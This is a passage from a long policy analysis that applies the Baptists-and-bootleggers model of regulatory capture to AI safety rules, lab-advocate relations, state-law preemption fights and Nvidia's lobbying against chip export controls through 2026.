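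Cochrane's historical evidence supports his argument less than it seems to. He says that warnings about safety and consumer harm proved wrong when the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and telephones. But the 1978 airline reform removed controls on fares and routes, and kept the federal safety certification of aircraft that produced the rulebook he admires. The episode shows that airlines had captured the regulation of prices and entry, but it provides little evidence about safety rules. The aviation example also depends on engineers surviving to learn from each crash. People who fear an AI catastrophe doubt that the first one would leave the same opportunity.

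Cochrane was still arguing about this in 2026, after a group of prominent economists called on governments to "act now to understand" AI and to steer it. Bourne's *That Economists' Statement About AI* lists job losses first among the risks the economists discussed. On the Cato Institute podcast *AI Must We Act Now*, the host asked Cochrane whether politicians could steer a technology without protecting the largest companies. Capture has thus become a common objection to AI policy of any kind, not just to the safety rules that first prompted it.

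In the interview *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell 2024), Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation at Victoria University of Wellington, also suspects that compliance costs favour the richest companies, though she doesn't accuse anyone. She wonders whether regulators half intend this, because a few rich developers would serve as an insurance fund if something went wrong. That would be a public-interest reason for an outcome that looks exactly like capture. Howell would rely on industry practice and on laws that apply after harm occurs, and she cites a Stanford count of only 123 AI incidents in 2023. The low number of reported incidents is reassuring about everyday products but provides almost no evidence about rare disasters.

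Others put less weight on capture than on timing. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, starts from the laws that already cover AI, such as the antitrust rules that the Justice Department was applying to rent-setting software. He answers the title question of *Should the Federal Government Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) with "no, not at this time". James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, objects to "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rulemaking, a phrase he borrows from a former head of the EPA. But in *Rules for Robots* he accepts regulation where current law is inadequate and market failures are substantial, and he thinks existential risks may need more aggressive treatment than ordinary ones. Broughel thus gives conditions that would justify a rule, whereas "not at this time" and "after experience" leave open how much experience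 is enough.

### Courts or private certifiers?

If legislatures are prone to capture, one alternative is to leave AI to judges. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes the fullest case for this in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that general rules on negligence, fraud and contract can handle AI as they handled earlier inventions. His discussion of capture draws on Stigler, Peltzman and the economist Mancur Olson, but not Yandle.

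Dickinson's main example is California's privacy law of 2018. A property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators feared that voters would approve it. They hurriedly passed their own law to head it off, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. Industry groups worked on the bill's definitions and exemptions rather than trying to defeat it. In its own assessment, the state said small firms would probably bear a disproportionate share of the costs.

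The example supports Dickinson's claim that incumbents shape technology laws, but it is a poor example of bootlegging because the companies did not ask for a privacy law and only got a softer one in place of the strict one they faced. He gives a better example in a footnote. In a March 2025 letter, OpenAI urged the US government to ban models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor that publishes its models' weights. This fits P3 because the ban would restrict a rival, and the national security argument would provide moral cover.

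His conclusion also goes further than his evidence. He writes that the choice is between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be". Yet a page earlier he says the privacy law meaningfully expanded users' rights, and he denies that regulation is futile.

Ball doubts that courts could regulate AI adequately through liability suits. Under a negligence standard like SB 1047's, judges ask whether the developer could have foreseen the harm that a customer did with its model. Ball argues that almost any harm is foreseeable from a machine that can do anything an intelligent person can do. Victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks AI will become the same kind of basic infrastructure. Litigation is also wasteful. By the estimates he cites, victims receive about half of the money paid out in tort cases, compared with 85 percent under the federal scheme for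 vaccine injuries.

Ball disagrees with everyone above about capture. He accepts that regulated firms influence the rules in their favor, but says that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He worries more about the professions that AI threatens, such as teachers, doctors, lawyers and the media, because a central AI regulator would give them all one place to lobby for restrictions. He cites a Nevada bill as an example of rules that would require a licensed professional to review AI output. His account is closer to the Sunday closing story than Yandle's own version is, because such rules would restrict chatbots but not the lawyers who sell a substitute for them.

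Ball's solution is to end the government's monopoly on regulating. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify labs, and a lab that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse. He credits the idea to Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, which proposed that governments set the goals and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from a private regulator. (The journal *Jurimetrics* published a version in 2026.)

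It is awkward that this proposal for capture-resistant regulation came from people with ties to AI companies. Gillian Hadfield listed an affiliation with OpenAI when it appeared, and Jack Clark is the Anthropic co-founder whom Sacks later accused of pursuing regulatory capture. These ties don't make the design bad, but it has two weak points that someone looking for bootleggers should check. A company that chooses its own regulator may choose a lenient one, though Ball includes safeguards against this. Joining may also cost more than small labs can afford, which was Perault's objection to SB 813.

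In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, an article in *AI & Society*, Thomas Metcalf (2025) notes the wide public support for AI safety rules but argues that the field has enormous potential for capture. He criticises several proposals for reducing it and offers no single remedy. He defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, whereas a bootlegger in Yandle's sense need only gain from the regulation.

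### The case for rules despite capture

Economists who favour safety rules can accept nearly all of the points above. They argue that a lab does not bear the full cost of a disaster it causes, and that neither lawsuits nor waiting will correct this. The economist Steven Shavell described the general problem in 1984, which is that liability deters too little when the possible harm exceeds the injurer's assets.

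Suppose a lab with $10 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a $1 billion precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $5 billion of expected damage, so society should want it. But the lab cannot pay out more than it owns, so the precaution lowers its expected liability by only $50 million, and the lab will not spend $1 billion on it.

Suppose a law compels the precaution, but the biggest labs shape it to weaken competition, which costs customers another $2 billion. Even captured in this way, the law does $2 billion more good than harm. It would do more harm than good if the chance of disaster were 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, or if lobbyists weakened the precaution to a fifth of its intended effect. So rejecting a rule because firms will profit from it requires estimating both the danger and how much of the protection survives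 the lobbying.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss drew the same distinction in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They call capture strong when the public would be better off with no rule, and weak when the rule has lost some of its value but is still worth having. Arguments for holding off on regulation depend on capture being strong. As Dickinson describes it, California's privacy law looks like a case of weak capture.

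*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023), an early case for government rules on the most capable models, cites both the book and Stigler's 1971 article. Anton Korinek is an economist, and several of his coauthors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A reader of Yandle would reasonably notice these affiliations, but they don't change the argument about damage that companies don't pay for.

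Daron Acemoglu, the economist Cochrane was arguing against, offers the best answer to Cochrane's advice to wait. He and Todd Lensman built a model in which society learns about a new technology's risks as it spreads. Gradual adoption is best in the model because it gives society time to learn before the damage can grow large, but companies that don't bear all the harm adopt too quickly. Cochrane cites learning from experience as a reason to delay regulation, whereas in this model it is a reason to slow the technology. But the model assumes that government pursues the public interest, an assumption public choice economists reject.

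*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. It finds that a badly designed minimum standard can reduce overall safety, because the first company does less to ensure safety and relies on what the law requires of the second. Better-designed rules can raise safety and leave both companies better off. This bears on P1 because a lab could support such a rule out of self-interest without wanting to hurt any rival, so its support alone would not show that it was a bootlegger in the harmful sense Andreessen intends.

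Finally, a company that can capture a legislature can use its influence to block a law altogether. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and the experts mainly feared that capture would produce weak AI regulation or none. Even the forum post *Reverse regulatory capture*, which applies Yandle's terms to AI, also says that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the EU's rules. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases that fit its patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Because the researchers chose articles published around those four events, the total doesn't measure how common capture is. Much of this research treats capture chiefly as a way for companies to escape regulation, whereas economists in Yandle's tradition expect companies to seek regulation.

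## Why safety advocates say they are not allied with the labs

Safety advocates accused of providing cover for the big AI companies reply that they want governments to regulate those same companies. Many of them want the labs to stop building more powerful models. They have picketed lab offices and asked a court to halt the labs' work, and OpenAI has subpoenaed some of them.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that the fear of AI catastrophe did not start with the companies. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He adds that lab leaders gave the same warnings before they had labs to protect.

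These are good arguments against a conspiracy, but the model does not require one. Baptists and bootleggers could disagree about almost everything else and still keep the bars closed on Sunday by supporting the same law. A disagreement counts against the model when it is about the rule itself, because if advocates want a clause that every lab opposes, nobody is playing the bootlegger's role.

### A ban with no obvious bootlegger

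The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, has twice asked for a halt. In March 2023, its open letter called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The labs carried on, and three years later FLI noted in its *Statement* (2026) on a new warning from Anthropic that nobody had heeded the letter.

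Even that letter may have had a bootlegger among its signers. Elon Musk signed it about two weeks after incorporating X.AI, the company that became xAI, and a pause in frontier development would have given his new company time to catch up. But Musk was competing with the leading labs, so his signature is not evidence that safety advocates were allied with them.

FLI's second request went much further. On 22 October 2025, it launched a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin,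 2026) lists among the signatories the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the evangelical leader Walter Kim and the economist Daron Acemoglu. More than 50,000 people eventually signed, according to the Center for AI Safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were not among the signatories at the launch.

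The prohibition would stop the labs from making the product they are racing to build. In the Baptists and bootleggers model, bootleggers want limits on their competitors, not on the whole trade. The prohibition therefore resembles Yandle's hypothetical law against drinking on Sundays, rather than one against selling alcohol.

Russell weakens this point somewhat by saying that the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. If so, a lab with a large safety staff might have reason to support the rule, hoping to qualify before its rivals. That hope is unlikely to succeed, because the second condition is strong public support, which no lab can produce by good engineering. In a poll that FLI released with the statement, 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

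A lab with the best model on sale might also profit from a halt that stopped anyone from building a better one, as Weyerhaeuser profited from protections for the spotted owl. But investors value the labs largely for models that don't exist yet, so an open-ended ban would be expensive even for the leader. In 2026 Anthropic came to favour a different proposal, a temporary slowdown that would bind everyone.

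Neither the pause nor the prohibition became law. P4 predicts this outcome for a rule with only moral backers, though governments had other reasons to refuse, such as competition with China.

### OpenAI and its nonprofit critics

The longest public fight between a lab and its critics was about who should own OpenAI. The company started as a nonprofit in 2015, and when it later created a business arm, the nonprofit's board kept control. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the board would give up that control.

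Former employees had already begun to organise. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking labs to let staff raise safety concerns without retaliation and to drop agreements that barred former staff from criticising them. In April 2025, another group of former OpenAI employees joined law professors and AI scientists in *Not For Private Gain*, a letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's restructuring. The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, gathered more than 10,000 signatures for a letter asking OpenAI to be open about its plans, according to Briefly's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

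OpenAI conceded in part, announcing in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control and completing a revised restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had assets of roughly $130 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes continuing doubts about the foundation's independence from the company.

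Meanwhile, OpenAI subpoenaed its critics. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August the company served subpoenas on Encode, a small nonprofit that lobbies for AI laws, and on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. On 19 August a man brought similar papers to the home of Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to an NBC News report excerpted in the San Francisco Foundation's *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

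Musk was suing to stop OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI suspected that he or another rival was behind the nonprofits. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports Calvin's reply that the company seemed unable to believe that Encode's people "actually care about this". Encode had three full-time staff. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI #15*.

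OpenAI was in effect accusing nonprofits and rival companies of forming a Baptists and bootleggers coalition against it. The accusation had some basis, because both groups wanted the same decision for different reasons. Musk, who owned a competing lab, had asked the court to block OpenAI's restructuring, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his request. Meta, another competitor, had written to California's attorney general in December 2024 to oppose the restructuring. This fits Yandle's noncooperative pattern, but OpenAI suspected the cooperative one, in which the rivals pay the nonprofits. Calvin said that Encode had no funding from Musk and no communications with him. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas by saying that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case. That is evidence that they shared an aim, but not that Musk paid Encode.

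We can learn little about safety laws from the restructuring, because a person can want OpenAI to remain a charity without having any view on AI risk. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which also received a subpoena, said her organisation objected because OpenAI had built up its assets for a charitable purpose.

Some of OpenAI's requests did concern lawmaking, however. The Decoder reports that it demanded the Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers. Calvin said that OpenAI had also asked Encode about SB 53, a California safety bill then before the legislature. Kwon denied that the company had opposed the bill and said it had only submitted comments about harmonising it with other standards. If Calvin is right about the purpose of the requests, OpenAI was trying to weaken the advocates while they were negotiating a rule that would bind the company. That would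 count against an alliance between Encode and OpenAI, but not against one between Encode and another lab that liked the bill.

### The conflicts of 2026

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter of the group Stop AI went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, while Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors after fainting (The San Francisco Standard, 2025). Reichstadter went on for 30 days, and neither company responded (UnHerd, 2026).

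The protests grew in 2026. On 11 July, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind behind a banner reading "Stop the AI race" (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). A month later, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police removed them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). In October, protesters around the country called for a freeze on rapid AI development (KQED, 2026, *'Freeze AI Now'*).

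Anthropic received more of this hostility than its reputation for caution might suggest. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will hold back a model, and dropped its promises to pause on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone." Fortune (2026) recalled this remark in June, when Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and raised the possibility of a pause.

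The sharpest attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accused the company of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It concluded that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which had backed SB 1047, organised the statement. The heads of FLI, PauseAI and ControlAI signed it, as did Johnston and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. The offering, the largest ever, still raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. On the day of the offering, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic and demanded a ban on recursive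 self-improvement. Police arrested four who had blocked the entrance (The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day*, 2026).

The statement's signatories say that Anthropic has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". This sounds like Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, made by the people whom Sacks's allies call Baptists, but it could refer to either of two nearly opposite complaints. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that CAIS accuses Anthropic of lobbying to *weaken* safety bills. Other signatories come from the open-source world, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, and Joseph Jacks, who invests in open-source companies. They could mean that Anthropic lobbied for rules that burden open-source AI, which would make it a bootlegger. CAIS's complaint would make Anthropic an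 ordinary company trying to avoid costs, and such a conflict over a rule's content would be evidence against an alliance.

Some signatories had commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs River AI. But the statement doesn't propose a law, so there is no clause yet that anyone could profit from.

On 12 November, six days before the statement, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They asked for a binding order to freeze development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and quote warnings of catastrophe from the companies' own executives. No court had ruled on the claims when the report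 appeared.

The suit counts against the view that the labs and the advocates want the same thing. A freeze would bind the five companies in the suit and let their other competitors catch up, which is the opposite of what a bootlegger wants. The suit also shows that executives take a risk when they make the moral argument themselves, because their warnings can be used as evidence against them.

### Shared signatures, staff and donors

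Relations were much friendlier in May 2023, when CAIS published the *Statement on AI Risk*. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it alongside Hinton and Bengio. Yandle cited the statement when he called Altman a Baptist, and it remains the clearest case of advocates and lab chiefs making a moral appeal together.

The one-sentence statement on extinction risk is weak evidence of a coalition behind a rule because it contains no rule. Its signatories agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and they could go on to support licensing, a ban, voluntary testing or nothing at all. Two years later, when FLI asked for something specific, the three lab chiefs did not sign. Critics can fairly answer that a vague appeal suits a company, which gets credit for concern and stays free to bargain over the details. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press for PBS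 News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought that both labs were still seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

The two sides also share people. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, and sat on OpenAI's board after Open Philanthropy gave the lab $30 million. He joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

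Careers like these give labs and advocates a common vocabulary and probably make some advocates slower to attack their friends. They have also produced many of the labs' best-informed critics. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and then for the British government's AI institute before he signed the statement against Anthropic. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher, also signed it. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. Later that year, a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

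Some employees who stayed at the labs gave similar warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent (City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The model therefore can't simply place Baptists outside the labs and bootleggers inside them, because employees like Hubinger are safety advocates paid by a lab. In November 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were also accusing their own managers of putting the race first (The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, 2026).

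Financial ties are harder to dismiss. McCune accused safety groups of serving corporate interests without naming a donor who stood to gain, but two such donors exist. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the safety movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic. At the price of the November share sale, even 0.1% of the company was worth $1.5 billion. A donor with a stake that size could gain from a law that hurt Anthropic's competitors, whatever their reason for donating.

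If these donors were trying to protect Anthropic through the groups they funded, they have had little success. Tallinn co-founded FLI, whose chair and president both signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. CAIS, which organised that statement the day before the share sale, had received grants from Open Philanthropy, which gave away Moskovitz's money. Groups working to protect their donors' investments would have been unlikely to choose that day. Donors could still have a subtler influence, since they can decide which groups grow, and a group that hopes for another grant may be careful about whom it criticises.

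Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, had a tie that fits Yandle's definition more closely. He co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, and opponents of SB 1047 pointed out in 2024 that a law requiring safety checks could bring the company customers. This was a real conflict of interest, though it involved a testing company rather than a large lab. Hendrycks announced that he would give up his shares. He has also advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, for a token salary of one dollar.

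### Working with the labs or against them

Much of the argument about alliances goes wrong because people treat safety advocates as one group. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of Christiano's centre, needs the labs' cooperation to test their models, but says it takes no payment from them for evaluations. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political nonprofit, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Because the group campaigns for rules that Anthropic supports, the gift fits Yandle's cooperative pattern almost exactly. Whether Anthropic is a bootlegger depends on whether those rules would earn it money.

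Other advocates regard industry money as disqualifying. Gage distinguishes the safety faction from a group she calls AI populists, who draw support from teachers' unions as well as technology workers and want to make the industry's donations a political liability. The populists think the main problem is who controls AI, whereas the safety faction fears the technology itself. Stop AI and PauseAI also fear the technology, but they reject the labs' claim that someone responsible has to build it first.

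Even people who accept donations from lab investors disagree about Anthropic. Much AI safety funding comes from the effective altruism movement, and *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on its forum, lists complaints that Anthropic's oversight trust is weak and that the company made departing staff sign secret promises not to criticise it. OpenAI also used such promises until 2024. They make former employees' silence poor evidence that they approve of the company they left.

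The outright opponents are divided over tactics. By 2 December 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, had spent ten days on hunger strike outside Anthropic. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, found a gap between how urgent advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic action. The campaigns also disagree about their aims. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the climate movement's factions all want less warming, whereas screenwriters, opponents of data centres and people worried about superintelligence want different things from AI policy.

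The model fits advocates who cooperate with labs far better than it fits those who want the labs closed. A group that negotiates a reporting law with Anthropic's support may be half of Yandle's coalition, but a group has no such partner if it wants Anthropic to stop training models. It may still help the labs unintentionally. Legislators who hear demands for a ban may come to see a disclosure law as the moderate choice, which would benefit a lab that prefers disclosure to a ban.

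## How the model applies to the campaign against AI regulation

Yandle's model can also fit the campaign against AI regulation, with libertarians and China hawks as the Baptists and AI developers, chip makers and venture capitalists as the bootleggers. The campaign's supporters argue that AI rules threaten liberty, endanger open-source software and could cost the United States its lead over China. Many of them also run or invest in companies that would earn more with fewer rules.

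Dudley had already applied the model to deregulation in her 2018 paper, which covered the first 18 months of Donald Trump's first term. Trump had ordered agencies to remove two rules for every new one. She found that which moral arguments succeed depends on the administration. Barack Obama's officials listened to environmental arguments, and their rules hurt coal and helped natural gas and renewable energy. Trump's officials preferred arguments about jobs, security and "winning!" They cited coal jobs when they set out to reverse Obama's limits on power-station emissions, and the reliability of the electricity grid when they considered subsidies for coal plants. An industry can also change its argument. When many environmental groups stopped supporting corn ethanol, the ethanol lobby began to talk about protecting rural America.

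In the a16z podcast *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) describe a shift in AI policy between 2023 and 2025 from "pause AI" to "win the AI race", which they attribute partly to China's rapid progress. The firm wanted lighter rules under both Biden and Trump, but its arguments were far more welcome under Trump.

Dudley's other main finding fits the reversed model less well. Agencies classed 13 of the 33 costliest rules of those 18 months as deregulatory, and she saw fewer signs of Baptists and bootleggers behind these than behind ordinary regulation. Companies welcomed the slowdown in new rules, but they often defended existing ones because they had already paid to comply or because the rules kept competitors out. Officials told her they were surprised that banks didn't support major changes to the Dodd-Frank Act. Most of the bootleggers in her paper therefore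 resist deregulation.

Dudley also suggests that a rule is easier to repeal before businesses have complied with it. The Agriculture Department scrapped a rule on organic livestock that the Obama administration had issued on its last day. She thinks that a few years later every organic farm would have complied or closed, and nobody would have been left to ask for repeal. If AI companies behave the same way, they can be expected to fight state laws hardest in the first years and lose interest once they have paid for compliance.

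### Liberty and the race with China

The liberty argument is older than AI. Cato Institute's *Deregulation Under Trump* quotes Donald McGahn, Trump's first White House counsel, calling the unaccountable administrative state "a direct threat to individual liberty". a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* makes a more practical complaint: states introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in a single year. The firm objects that many would impose paperwork on the people who build models instead of punishing harmful uses. The proposed remedy is for Washington to overrule the states, but many conservatives regard state independence as part of the liberty they are defending.

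The China argument avoids that problem. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) summarises it as the claim that fifty different legal regimes would slow American developers and give China an edge. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) objects that this reasoning makes leniency "the only patriotic option". Even Anthropic, which supports some safety laws, told the government that failing to meet AI's energy needs would put American technological leadership at risk.

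The argument assumes that China has one set of rules. *Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025) finds that Chinese local governments have been pivotal in carrying out AI policy and experimenting with it, and that China and the United States are partly converging on a fragmented approach. The comparison shows that a country can tolerate considerable local variation and remain a serious competitor, but it doesn't show that a patchwork is harmless, because Beijing still has more central control than Washington.

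### The attempts to block state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing senators to pass it. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban as too blunt.

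Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and many child-safety groups. Their side also included an economic interest, the record industry, which wanted to keep Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee senator, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

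The moratorium had more support than the vote margin suggests. *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* argues that it came close to passing, and once Blackburn had withdrawn, its remaining supporters had little reason to vote for a measure that was going to fail. The defeat still fits poorly with P4, the prediction that measures with both moral and commercial backers pass. Both the moratorium and the campaign to stop it had such backers, and Yandle's model can't predict which of two such coalitions will win.

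Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but it didn't make the final text. Trump then pursued an executive order. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) attributes the effort to "conservative ideology, cash, and China", and describes how opponents, including some Republican state leaders, delayed the order for a few weeks.

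On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration disliked. The order also called for a federal law that would override state AI laws but spare those on child safety. This exemption took away one of the opponents' best arguments.

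Sacks, as AI czar, was to help draft that law. Dudley had warned about such posts in 2018. She thought czars were well placed to coordinate bootleggers and Baptists because they have a narrow mission and don't need Senate confirmation. Sacks comes close to what she described, since he was a venture capitalist who argued against state laws by citing start-ups and the race with China.

However, an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal preemption move since the order. Colorado's AI law is being fought over in court, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes the state as the test case.

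Congress came closest to a bargain on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. States would have to suspend their laws on AI development for three years. Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered something in return, an audit every six months of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

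Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that dozens of AI bills were before Congress by September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus on any of them. At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not preempted state AI laws, and the administration's main tools were lawsuits and the threat to withhold money.

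### Do the firms want one national law?

P5 says that both kinds of backer prefer one national statute to many state rules. The companies' complaints about a patchwork fit this well.

In Yandle's model, firms want a national rule because it keeps entrants out everywhere, but the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws would have kept nobody out. *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* argues that if state laws were really an existential threat, the industry would have accepted serious federal rules in exchange for eliminating them. Instead, it first asked for a ten-year ban on state laws and offered nothing in return. This is good evidence of what the industry wanted most, but weaker evidence that it prefers a patchwork of state laws to a compromise, because people who expect to bargain often start with an extreme demand. The industry is also divided, as Anthropic's opposition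 to the moratorium shows.

Advocates fit P5 even less well, since many of them have defended the states' power to regulate AI. In 2025 they were choosing between state rules and no rules, a choice that P5 does not cover. *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* points out that nobody who cared about any harm from AI wanted broad preemption with nothing in return, so groups with very different worries could unite against it.

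The June 2026 draft was a fairer test because it contained federal duties, and most of the advocates who spoke up still opposed it. They may have thought the audits too weak to justify the trade, or doubted that Congress would pass anything better when the three years were up. Either way, the prediction needs a condition that Yandle did not state: campaigners prefer a national law only if they expect it to be about as strict as the state laws it replaces.

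### Nvidia and the chip export controls

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, has fought a different kind of rule. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China to slow Chinese progress in AI, and Nvidia lost a large market as a result. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the restrictions a failure in 2025. He argued that they pushed Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei, and that America would do better if the world built its AI on American technology.

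CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run a nearly $10.5 million lobbying campaign to preserve the industry's ability to sell to China. He worked partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he was a longtime board member. Sources told CBS that he also spoke several times a day to government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

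For a time Nvidia got much of what it wanted. In August 2025 it agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from a weaker chip, the H20, in return for permission to sell it in China. That December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, in return for a 25 percent share of the revenue. Members of Congress responded with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review such sales. The House added the measure to the annual defence bill in July 2026, and Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften it (Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

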